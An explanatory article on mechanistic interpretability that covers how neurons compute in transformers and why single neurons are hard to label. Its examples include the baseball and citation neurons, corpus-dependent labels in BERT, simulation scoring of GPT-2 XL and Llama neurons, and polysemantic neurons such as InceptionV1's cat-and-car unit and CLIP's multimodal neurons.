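# Neurons and features as units for interpreting neural networks, and why single neurons are hard to label

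## Neurons, activations and two questions about them

An artificial neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers, each made of many small computing units called neurons. Engineers choose the network's layout and training procedure. Training then sets the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, but nobody writes down what any part of the trained network is for. Interpretability is the effort to find out what those parts do. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that studies the computations inside a network instead of only comparing inputs with outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this branch at length.

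Anyone studying the inside of a network has to decide what to count as one part. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that tracing how a model reached an answer, including reasoning steps missing from its text, requires discrete units. A unit that stands for several unrelated things, or a set of units that leaves out some of the computation, can make a model look safe when it is not.

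The neuron is the natural first choice of unit for interpreting a neural network, since every network is already divided into neurons. Much of the field decided some years ago that it was the wrong unit, but some researchers are now changing their minds.

### What a neuron computes

A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple fixed function, the nonlinearity. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a case small enough to do by hand. The neuron has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and it receives the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6:

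(0.34 × 0.2) + (−0.02 × 0.4) + (1.01 × 0.6) = 0.666

The nonlinearity in this example is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the activation is 0.666. Without a nonlinearity, a stack of layers could compute no more than a single layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum.

Two more neurons in the example receive the same three inputs through different weights. Their sums are 1.574 and −3.018, and ReLU turns the negative one into zero. The layer's response to this input is therefore the list (0.67, 1.57, 0), called its activation vector. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in the layer's activation space, which has three axes, one per neuron. A different input gives a different point. A layer with ten thousand neurons has an activation space of ten thousand dimensions, which nobody can picture, but the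 arithmetic is the same.

The neuron basis is the coordinate system in which each axis is one neuron. Other coordinate systems could describe the same values, but this one is special because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons have the weighted sums 1 and −1. ReLU turns the point (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the axes are first rotated by 45 degrees, the same point has coordinates of about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1). The result depends on which axes ReLU is applied along, and in a real network those are the neuron axes. Researchers call such a coordinate system a privileged basis. This is a reason to look for meaning along the neuron axes, but it doesn't guarantee that training put any there.

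### Neurons in a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it carries along a vector called the residual stream. Two sorts of layer alternate. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron") process each token's vector on its own. Each layer reads the stream and adds its result to it. With x for the vector at one token, and leaving aside some rescaling, a block of the network does this:

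x becomes x + Attention(x), and then x becomes x + MLP(x)

In the attention step, x also stands for the vectors at other tokens. At any depth, the stream is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

In a transformer, "neuron" means a hidden unit of an MLP layer. The simplest version of such a unit is the one from the example above: neuron number i has a vector of input weights kᵢ and takes its dot product with x, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up. A nonlinearity f then gives the activation. What the example lacked is the other side of the neuron. Each neuron also has a fixed output vector vᵢ, as long as the residual stream itself, and the layer adds up these vectors in proportion to the activations. Leaving out constant terms, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) writes the layer in essentially this form:

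aᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

If the neuron with activation 0.666 had the output vector (1, 0, −2), it would add (0.666, 0, −1.332) to the stream. On another input it would add a larger or smaller multiple of the same vector, or nothing.

An MLP layer usually has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has numbers, so it expands the vector and then compresses it again. This makes it easy to confuse two things that could both be called the MLP's output: the activations aᵢ, and the sum that the layer adds to the stream. The confusion has affected comparisons between the network's own units and learned ones. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier work on tracing computations used the coordinates of the sum as its baseline in such comparisons. The argument for a privileged basis does not cover those coordinates or the coordinates of the residual stream, because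 no nonlinearity acts on them separately. They may still not be wholly arbitrary. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that similar response patterns recur along single residual-stream coordinates in independently trained models. One explanation it offers is that a coordinate that gets most of its input from a few MLP neurons takes on their response pattern.

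### One neuron, two signs

A ReLU neuron is either silent or positive. Most neurons that researchers now study are different, because the models they come from use gated MLP layers. The common design is SwiGLU, which *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists in the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families. Each neuron has two sets of input weights and computes two weighted sums, a gate value g and a second value u. Its activation is

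a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g × sigmoid(g)

and the sigmoid is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. When g is large, SiLU(g) is nearly g itself. When g is very negative it is nearly zero, and in between it never falls below about −0.28. So the gate decides whether anything much gets through, and u can make the result positive or negative. With g = 2 and u = 1.5 the activation is about 2.64. Keep the gate where it is, change u to −1.5, and the activation is −2.64. The neuron now subtracts its output vector from the stream where before it added it.

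A label for such a neuron has to cover both cases, which may be unrelated. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) documents a neuron with an activation of 2.76 on a line of code full of comparisons and minus signs, and 2.74 on a sentence explaining that x − y equals x + (−y). Its strongest negative activations are on unrelated text, with −4.53 on a sentence about something that did not happen until 1817 and −3.49 on a phrase about effectiveness "for many years". A researcher who looked only at the strongest positive activations would call it a neuron for negation and sign, and would miss its largest responses, which are negative.

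The weights make this less surprising. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, show that a gated neuron is selective for roughly one pattern in the residual stream when its activation is large and positive, and for another when it is large and negative. The two patterns are nearly perpendicular, so an input that matches one has no particular tendency to match the other. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, one per sign, with opposite output vectors.

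A neuron's pre-activation is its weighted sum before the nonlinearity is applied, and its activation is the result. ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero, while the smooth functions that have largely replaced it turn them into small negative activations. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) found that models use these negative values. Clamping only the negative pre-activations of a small group of neurons damaged the models' grammar far more than doing the same to randomly chosen neurons.

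### Two questions

We can ask two similar-sounding questions about a network's neurons and activations. The first is which property of the input a given neuron's activation represents. The second is where and how the network encodes a given property that some inputs have and others do not. A property is something true of the input, such as "this text is in German", whether or not the network encodes it. A feature is the network's encoding of a property. Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts the property and causally affects what the model does with it. Under this definition, a feature need not be a neuron.

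Researchers also use different methods to answer the two questions. To label a neuron, they usually collect the inputs on which it is most active and look for what those inputs share. To locate a property, they collect inputs with and without it and look for differences in the activations that separate the two groups, often by training a simple classifier called a probe.

We can fully answer the question about the property and still have no label for any neuron. For example, a layer with two neurons might give the activations (1, 0) and (3, 2) on two inputs that have the property, and (0, 1) and (2, 3) on two that lack it. The first activation minus the second is then 1 whenever the property is present and −1 whenever it is absent, which fully describes how the layer encodes the property on these four inputs. But the first neuron alone takes the values 1 and 3 with the property and 0 and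 2 without it, so no threshold on its activation separates the two cases.

Something similar happens in real models. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether activations reveal the presence of each of 1,500 two-word phrases. Probes that read neurons scored 0.988 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then looked up the text on which each selected neuron was most active, and found that the neuron almost never fired on the phrase there. The neurons carried usable information about the phrases, but anyone labelling them from their strongest activations would have described something else.

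Even a correct label for one neuron may not show how the network as a whole encodes a property. Feucht and Bau relay an example from work on how neurons change with model size. A small model might have a single neuron for text in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for acronyms, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. Someone who correctly labels the acronym neuron still does not know how the large model encodes capital letters in general. The same caution applies to encodings spread over many neurons. Barez and colleagues note that even if one direction in activation space controls whether a model refuses a request, the network may also encode refusal elsewhere.

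### From grandmother cells to language models

The two questions have the same answer when a single neuron responds to a single thing and no other neuron responds to it. Neuroscientists call such a neuron a grandmother cell. Jerry Lettvin coined the term around 1969 while teaching at MIT, in a comic story about a surgeon who cures a patient's obsession with his mother by removing every cell that responds to her. People mostly brought up the idea to argue against it, although Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed something similar a few years earlier. In 2005, researchers recording from patients with epilepsy reported neurons that responded to very different pictures of one celebrity, and in Halle Berry's case to her written name as well, but they did not conclude that a single cell represented each person. Feucht and Bau add that Gabriel Kreiman, who co-wrote the paper, has since come to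 doubt this line of work.

For artificial networks, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, distinguished local from distributed representations, and the field still uses this distinction. In a local representation, each entity has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. They granted that the local scheme is easier to understand and build, but argued for the distributed one because of what it does without extra machinery, especially generalization. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the change in its weights also affects what it predicts for gorillas, because the two patterns overlap. The same overlap causes interference when the items are unrelated.

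A single unit can still have a meaning in a distributed representation. Hinton and colleagues suggested that each active unit stands for a "microfeature", a small aspect that the item shares with other items. Barez and colleagues credit a separate Hinton paper from the same year with showing that networks can learn such representations for themselves, with neurons that encode interpretable features of the concepts. Paul Smolensky's work gave less reason to expect that units could be interpreted one at a time. Arora and colleagues trace to his 1986 work the point that the concepts a network computes with need not line up with its neurons. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) called the activities of individual units "subsymbols". In his account, what an older style of theory would write as one symbol typically corresponds to many subsymbols, which stand for features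 finer than the concepts people consciously use.

When deep networks began to work well, researchers still looked at single neurons, with encouraging results. In 2009 Dumitru Erhan took a network trained on handwritten digits and adjusted input images until they activated a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. Neurons in early layers responded most strongly to lines and curves in particular places, and those in late layers to whole digits. Feucht and Bau describe later work on photographs that matched units to the objects in the image regions that activated them. In these image networks, a "neuron" is a filter that produces a map across the picture, not one number. Silencing a single snow unit cut a classifier's accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 percentage points, and silencing twenty tree units in an image generator removed more than half the tree pixels from its pictures. A model trained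 to match images with captions had a Spider-Man neuron, which its discoverers compared to the Halle Berry cell.

By 2016, researchers inspecting recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time, had found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length and negation. Wes Gurnee and colleagues later searched transformers with probes limited to a few neurons, sometimes just one. They found neurons in the middle layers for broad properties, such as whether the text is Python code. They also found polysemantic neurons, each active on multiple unrelated word sequences, in the early layers.

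Because of neurons like these, much of the field gave up on the neuron basis and trained second models to find better units. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, from November 2026, describes a recent trend back to studying MLP neurons. One example it gives is Arora and colleagues' finding that circuits traced through neurons can be as sparse as circuits traced through learned features.

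## What a neuron's label claims: the baseball and citation examples

Most neuron labels come from the same procedure. A researcher runs a large collection of texts through the network and records the neuron's activation at every token. The researcher then ranks the texts by their highest activation, reads the first ten or twenty, known as the neuron's top-activating examples, and writes down what they have in common. When the network is a language model, the reader is now often another language model. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, traces this practice to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023).

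When the ten texts that activate a neuron most strongly, out of a million, share a subject, the pattern is rarely a coincidence. But a label is a claim about how the neuron responds to every input the network might receive, and the researcher has read only a handful of texts, all from the top of the neuron's activation range.

### Four things a label could mean

Suppose the label is "baseball". Whoever wrote it may be making any of these claims:

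- The neuron fires whenever a text is about baseball.
- It fires only on texts about baseball.
- Its activation rises with how much a text is about baseball.
- The rest of the network uses its output as a sign of baseball.

One of these claims can be true while the others are false. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 texts are about baseball. A neuron that fires on only 20 texts, all about baseball, misses the other 80 baseball texts. Another neuron might fire on all 100 baseball texts but also on 300 others, so three quarters of the texts it fires on are about something else.

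In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) use "sensitivity" to mean firing whenever the property is present and "specificity" to mean firing only then. They checked both on a learned feature for Arabic script, which is a direction found by a sparse autoencoder and not a neuron. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 25% among the feature's weakest activations and 98% among activations above 5, so the feature looks more specific when only strong activations count as firing. It was not perfectly sensitive, because in five examples it did not fire on the Arabic prefix for "the", where a different learned feature fired instead. To test whether the network used the feature, they removed it from the activations, and the network became worse at predicting Arabic text.

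A label based on top examples is weakest as a claim about how much of the neuron's behavior it describes. It can be right about every example the researcher read and still miss most of what the neuron does. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) found that in vision models, the highest activations account for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect. The inputs that cause lower activations are often very different and can't be reliably predicted from the top ones.

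Two neurons can fire on the same tokens but serve different functions. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, an OpenAI announcement with the same title as the paper by Bills and colleagues, gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. The label "periods" would be correct whether the neuron indicates that the next word needs a capital letter or adds one to a count of sentences.

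Neuroscientists apply similar tests to brain cells. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) lists sensitivity, specificity and effect on behaviour among the usual criteria, but defines specificity more strictly. A cell's response has to track the property even when the experimenter holds a related property fixed, and labels for artificial neurons need the same kind of check. For example, people are less certain which way a pattern is tilted when its contrast is low. A cell that tracks only contrast will therefore seem to track uncertainty unless the experimenter holds contrast constant and varies uncertainty in another way.

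### Baseball: one cluster of texts, many labels

Imagine a neuron whose ten top texts are all reports of baseball games from American newspapers. This neuron is invented for illustration. In one report Chicago beats Boston with a late home run, and the other nine are much the same. "Baseball" fits all ten texts. So do "sport", "scoring plays" and "American place names". The ten texts give no reason to prefer any of these labels, and reading a hundred more reports like them would not help. What would help is texts in which the four properties come apart:

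| Text | "baseball" | "sport" | "scoring plays" | "American place names" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pitcher's training routine in Japan | fires | fires | silent | silent |
| A goal in a football match in Madrid | silent | fires | fires | silent |
| A weather forecast for Chicago and Boston | silent | silent | silent | fires |
| A home run in a game in Osaka | fires | fires | fires | silent |

If exactly one of the four labels is right, the texts about the pitcher and the goal are enough to identify it, because each label predicts a different pair of results. But the right label may not be on the list. A neuron that activates on neither text could be responding to American place names, or it could activate only when baseball and scoring appear together. The texts about the forecast and the game in Osaka distinguish between those two possibilities.

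A less obvious possibility is that the neuron detects American English, since all ten reports are written in it. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a first-layer neuron in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, that distinguishes American from Commonwealth English. To rule this out, a researcher could check whether the baseball neuron still activates on a report of the same game with British spellings.

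Neurons are hard to label from natural texts because each text has many properties at once, some of which may not affect the neuron's activation. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018) compared five-word sequences found in a corpus with sequences constructed to activate a unit as strongly as possible. In one of the models, function words such as "the" and "of" seemed to matter based on the corpus search, but they rarely appeared in the constructed sequences.

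There is also a simple mathematical reason why top examples can't rule out a label that is too broad. Write A for the set of inputs on which the neuron is active and L for the set of inputs the label covers. Someone who checks whether the label fits the top examples is measuring

(number of inputs in both A and L) / (number of inputs in A)

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, work through a case with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron for pets fires on the first three. "Pet" scores 1 on this measure, and so does "animal", since every pet is an animal. Dividing the overlap by the size of L instead gives "animal" only 0.5, but then "dog" and "cat" score 1 along with "pet". Dividing it by the number of inputs in A or L or both singles out the right label, giving 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and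 0.33 for "cat". In the baseball case, "sport" corresponds to "animal". Every text about baseball is also about sport, so any top example that counts against "sport" also counts against "baseball".

Real labels show the same ambiguity. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the internals of language models, lists a learned feature from the twelfth layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. One language model labelled it "baseball". Another wrote that it fires on "baseball game terminology, especially words describing scoring plays and events". The second label describes the feature as a neuron, but it is a direction in the residual stream found by a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features. Another feature from the same source has three labels: "Baseball", information about Major League players and their statistics, and mentions of the word "Baseball". On a text about a Major League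 pitcher that never uses the word "baseball", this feature should fire if either of the first two labels is right, but not if the third is.

Actual neurons are also hard to label. *NeuronScope* (2026) lists competing descriptions of one neuron: the token "Rolla" (the name of a town in Missouri), towns linked to notable institutions or events, and the name of any populated place in the world.

Wording makes the ambiguity worse. In the label about scoring plays, "especially" could mean that the neuron fires on all baseball terms and most strongly on scoring plays, or that the labeller saw mostly scoring plays and was hedging. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) make the same complaint in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* about labels of the form "a general thing, specifically a narrower thing". They also found that more than 30% of the labels from Bills and colleagues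 contain the words "related to". A label such as "pizza and related food items" could cover the ingredients of pizza or all Italian food. Nobody can test such a label until someone decides which texts it covers.

### Citations: several clusters, no common label

Bricken and colleagues studied a small language model with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. One of these neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

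Many labels fit all of the baseball neuron's top examples, but no label fits all of the citation neuron's, unless it is as empty as "text". By reading more texts, a researcher could find out which kind of baseball label is right, but could not find a common theme for the citation neuron if it has none. A researcher who happened to read only citations would label that neuron "citations" and be wrong about most of the kinds of text it responds to.

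We could label the neuron "citations, dialogue, HTTP requests or Korean". That list is accurate as far as it goes, but we can't use it to predict whether the neuron also responds to other kinds of text, such as recipes. The label "baseball", by contrast, lets us predict how a neuron will respond to a baseball text nobody has tried yet. The list also doesn't explain what information later parts of the network can get from the neuron, since its activation alone does not show which of the four kinds of text is present.

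The two problems can occur together, because each item on the list is ambiguous in the way "baseball" is. "Citations", for example, could mean academic prose in general or only the bracketed markers. A learned feature on Neuronpedia has a label for each reading, one for "scientific publications" and one for in-text reference markers such as bracketed citation keys.

Some labelling methods now allow for several clusters. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes one that takes texts from the top 1% of activations, sorts them into five groups by similarity of content and writes a description for each group. This would suit the citation neuron, but it would also split the baseball neuron's reports into five groups, because the number is fixed in advance. *NeuronScope* instead has AI agents break a neuron's behaviour into separate conditions.

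Whether a neuron has one cluster or several can depend on the words we have. Another neuron in the model of Bricken and colleagues responds to a mixture of languages other than English, which could count as one property, "not English", or as several languages. In the 2018 work on constructed inputs, a "race" unit responds to words from both horse racing and motorbike racing, and English happens to have a word that covers both. According to OpenAI's announcement, some neurons may represent a single concept for which people have no word. Such a neuron would look as disorderly as the citation neuron. Estimates of how many neurons respond to unrelated things therefore depend on what researchers count as unrelated.

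### Labels that change with the corpus

A neuron's top-activating examples depend on which texts researchers choose to run through the model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at unit 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model released in 2018, and found a different pattern in each of three corpora, any of which would have supported a confident label on its own. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the top examples were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Among passages from Wikipedia, they were sentences that begin with a date and describe an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In a collection of novels, they were sentences about characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket.

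To see how general this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four corpora. Some sets were the top examples for a unit, some were the top examples for a random direction in the same space, and some were sentences drawn at random. The annotators did not know which sets were random draws. Two annotators judged each set, and both found a pattern in:

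- 80% of the 25 sets for units
- 82% of the 33 sets for random directions
- 14% of the 29 sets of random sentences

Each unit had about 2.5 different patterns on average across the four corpora.

The low figure for random sentences means that the patterns annotators found in the top examples were mostly real. But random directions did as well as the units, so a clear pattern is not evidence that that particular unit has its own meaning in the network. The result applies less directly to MLP neurons, because the units that Bolukbasi and colleagues call neurons are coordinates of the vector BERT produces for a whole sentence, not hidden units of an MLP layer. The argument for a privileged basis does not cover such coordinates, so there was less reason to expect them to do better than random directions.

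They explain the patterns mainly by geometry. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, and the four corpora occupy different regions of the space. For any direction, the sentences furthest along it in a given corpus tend to be neighbours, so they resemble each other. In another corpus, the furthest sentences are a different group of neighbours. The patterns also depended partly on the annotator, since one found an average of 0.56 per direction and another found 1.6.

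Some patterns held across corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a unit's activation increased. This happened for between 23% and 30% of unit-word pairs within a single corpus, where chance would give 1.7%, and for about 2% in all four corpora. That 2% is still far more than chance would produce across four corpora, but most patterns that appear in one corpus do not carry over to the others.

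Taking examples from a mixed corpus may reduce the risk of this illusion, but doesn't rule it out. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may escape the illusion, partly because its top examples for each neuron come from at least two sections of the Pile, a deliberately varied collection of text, and partly because it studies neurons that promote one particular next word, which may behave more consistently than others. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur for a neuron whose highest activations are all in one kind of text. The baseball neuron might be such a case. If it also responds weakly to computer code, its top examples from a mixed corpus would still all be about baseball.

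### Scoring a label by simulation

Bills and colleagues automated labelling and, more importantly, gave each label a score. They applied their method to GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 307,200 MLP neurons. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the steps. The researchers ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and took the 20 on which a neuron was most active. They showed these texts and the neuron's activations to GPT-4, a much larger model, which wrote a short explanation. Given only the explanation and a new text, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation at each token, a step the researchers called simulation. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

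For example, suppose the real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 5, and the simulator predicts 0, 2, 8, 0 and 5. The correlation is about 0.97. Perfect agreement would score 1, and unrelated predictions would score around 0 on average. Halving all the predictions would leave the score unchanged, because correlation measures whether the two sets rise and fall together, not whether they are equal.

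Most neurons scored badly. About 5,200 of the 307,200 (1.7%) received an explanation that accounted for more than half of the variation in their activations (a correlation of about 0.7). OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and described most of these as "not very interesting".

These scores depend on the explainer as well as the neuron, though many people took them as evidence that neurons are hard to interpret. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than humans did, and scores rose when the researchers used a stronger explainer or asked GPT-4 to come up with counterexamples and revise its explanation. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the neuron has no short description or GPT-4 failed to find one.

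High scores can also be misleading. Bills and colleagues computed most scores on a few top examples and five random texts, and Huang and colleagues explain how this can miss a label's errors. For example, a neuron might fire only on "2000" but be labeled "years 2000 and 2001", so half of what the label covers is wrong. The scoring would catch the error only if at least one of the five random texts contained "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the wrong label would get a perfect score in nearly every draw.

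Huang and colleagues then tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that had scored at least 0.8. They wrote sentences containing phrases each label covers, and separately collected phrases on which the neuron fires. The neurons fired on 64% of the phrases their labels covered, and the labels covered 50% of the phrases on which the neurons fired. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday but not on "Thursday" in another. Among these 300, labels with higher original scores did not do better in the new test.

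The problem comes from how the examples are chosen, not from correlation itself. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring labels by altering correct labels. They randomly deleted half of a label's examples, which makes it too narrow, or added wrong ones, which makes it too broad. Correlation detected both kinds of damage on a representative sample, but not on a mixture of top and random examples. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, takes examples from each tenth of a feature's activation range, along with texts that don't activate it, and asks a language model which ones contain the feature.

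None of these scores tests whether the network uses the neuron as its label suggests. Bills and colleagues did propose a way to do so, called ablation scoring. They replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how far the network's predictions moved:

score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the neuron's average activation)

A perfect simulation leaves the network's output unchanged and scores 1, while one no better than always guessing the neuron's average activation scores 0. Because this test took a lot of compute, the paper relied mostly on correlation.

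Huang and colleagues ran a different causal test. A network that reads "The year after 2023 is" should continue with 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, giving them the values they had for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, groups of neurons chosen by their labels had no more effect than randomly chosen groups. Groups chosen by how closely their activations tracked the relevant tokens had a much larger effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer. This is weak evidence against any one label, since hundreds of other neurons may also carry the year. The failure of the groups chosen by label is stronger evidence, and it suggests that the labels were a poor guide to what the neurons do.

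### Labels for every neuron in Llama

Eighteen months after OpenAI's work, the research organisation Transluce applied an improved version of the method to a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled all 458,752 of the model's MLP neurons. They described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, since the model's gated neurons can produce both. The two descriptions are sometimes related. For example, one neuron activates most negatively on text about the Pacific Northwest and most positively on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern sierra".

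The main improvement was to write many candidate labels and keep the best. For each sign of each neuron, a language model wrote 25 descriptions from varying selections of top examples, and a simulator trained for the purpose scored them on new texts. One neuron's top examples included a shareholder notice in capitals, a software bug report and passages in Russian and Italian. Five of its candidate labels scored as follows:

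| Candidate label, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |
| Tokens with capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Delimited technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |

Here, scoring picked one label out of several that a person might have accepted, which reading the examples alone could not do. It worked because the top examples were varied enough to separate the candidates and because the candidates included a good one.

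On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automatic labels scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for labels by a human expert who could revise each one to raise its score. With a simulator that had no special training, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34. The average in the original work on GPT-2 XL was 0.151. The models, texts and simulators all differ, so these figures do not measure how much easier Llama's neurons are to explain, but they show that the low scores of 2023 were not inherent to neurons. The whole job cost about $21,000, or under five cents per neuron.

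The newer labels have the same weakness as the older ones in the choice of texts. Choi and colleagues scored each label on 20 top examples and five random texts, and they acknowledge that their labels do not represent a neuron's full range. They found that the behaviour they wanted to understand sometimes depended on weaker activations that the label did not cover. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no biblical content.

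One remedy is to test a label on new inputs before accepting it. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a system that does this for vision models and came out earlier in 2024 than Transluce's labels. MAIA proposes what a unit responds to, generates or edits images to test the proposal, and revises its answer. For the baseball neuron, the pitcher in Japan and the goal in Madrid would be tests of this kind. By 2026, researchers were also using AI agents to describe neurons in language models.

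The resulting descriptions are still hard to judge. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* uses a language model to judge which of two descriptions of a neuron better fits a text that activates it. The model's instructions let a description win if any one of its themes fits the text, with no penalty for the others. This is fair to the citation neuron, which needs a list of themes, but it also means a description can gain by adding themes the neuron does not respond to.

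## Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated properties of the input, and a monosemantic neuron responds to one. The neuron that fires on citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text is plainly polysemantic. Many neurons are harder to classify because the definition gives no test for whether two properties are related.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) treat polysemantic neurons as a special case of "multifaceted" neurons, which respond to several different cases. One multifaceted neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet, responds to dogs' heads facing either left or right. Earlier layers detect the two orientations separately, but they are closely related cases.

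Breadth alone doesn't make a neuron polysemantic either. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes a neuron in the same network that responds to many sorts of ball. The paper's appendix has a harder case, a neuron that responds to both turtle shells and fretted instruments. This neuron sits among texture detectors, so it may simply respond to surfaces with a regular pattern of lines. Whether it responds to one concept or two depends on whether we count textures or objects.

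### Cat faces and car fronts

The best-known polysemantic neuron is unit 55 in mixed4e, a layer of InceptionV1. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found it by refining Erhan's method, which adjusts an image until it strongly activates a neuron. Erhan's method normally produces one image, which may show only one of the things the neuron responds to. They therefore generated several images at once and added a term to the objective that pushed them to differ. For unit 55, the images showed cats, foxes and car bodies. Olah and colleagues later described the neuron as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

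Olah and colleagues reject the explanation that the neuron only detects something cats and cars have in common, such as a pair of round, shiny spots that could be eyes or headlights. Such a neuron would be monosemantic, because it would respond to a single concept, though an odd one. But some of the generated pictures show a cat's eyes and whiskers, some show furry legs, and some show a shiny car front. The procedure adds things to a picture only because they raise the neuron's activation, and whiskers would not raise the activation of a shiny-spot detector.

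This is good but not conclusive evidence. *Feature Visualization* itself warns that pushing the pictures to differ can make unrelated things, such as eyes, appear in them. In 2026, some researchers reread the evidence on this neuron and disputed that it mixes unrelated things.

The same method can also show that a neuron is less mixed than it looks. For another InceptionV1 neuron, the ordinary procedure produced an image that seemed to show the top of a dog's head. The varied pictures included some without eyes, which suggested that the neuron mostly detects fur texture. The real photographs that activated it included one of a spoon with roughly the color and texture of dog fur, so one texture accounts for its response to both dogs and spoons.

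### One subject in many forms

A photograph of a person and the person's written name look different, as cat faces and car fronts do, but they have the same subject. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports neurons in CLIP, OpenAI's image-and-caption model, that respond to one subject in several such forms. The Spider-Man neuron responds to photographs of the costume, comic-book drawings and an image of the word "spider". These inputs look more varied than those of the cat-and-car neuron, but they share one abstract concept, or nearly one, since the neuron also fires on real spiders.

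OpenAI's announcement of the work gives some evidence that CLIP itself treats such different forms alike. A finance neuron responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". The researchers could get CLIP to classify a picture of a dog as a piggy bank by making this neuron fire.

Weak activations make a neuron harder to label. Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images that activated a Donald Trump neuron to different degrees. Of the images with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% related to Trump. The neuron also fires, less strongly, for Mike Pence. One of CLIP's neurons for Africa changes more abruptly. Its strongest activations are for flags and country names, while its middling ones are mostly for people's ethnicity. Whether this neuron represents one concept or two depends partly on how strong an activation must be to count.

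CLIP also has polysemantic neurons, and the things each one responds to often seem connected. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues call a neuron "conjoined" when its concepts overlap superficially, for example in spelling, but it also responds to images of each concept that don't involve the overlap. They could not rule out coincidence, because any two concepts might overlap in many ways.

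*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* also includes a rough count based on 50 neurons from CLIP's last convolutional layer. The researchers judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic with understandable parts, and 6% uninterpretable. Because the sample is so small, the interpretable share could be anywhere from 64% to 88%. It also depends on whether varied images of one subject count as a single concept, as the researchers were willing to assume.

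### Properties with no neuron of their own

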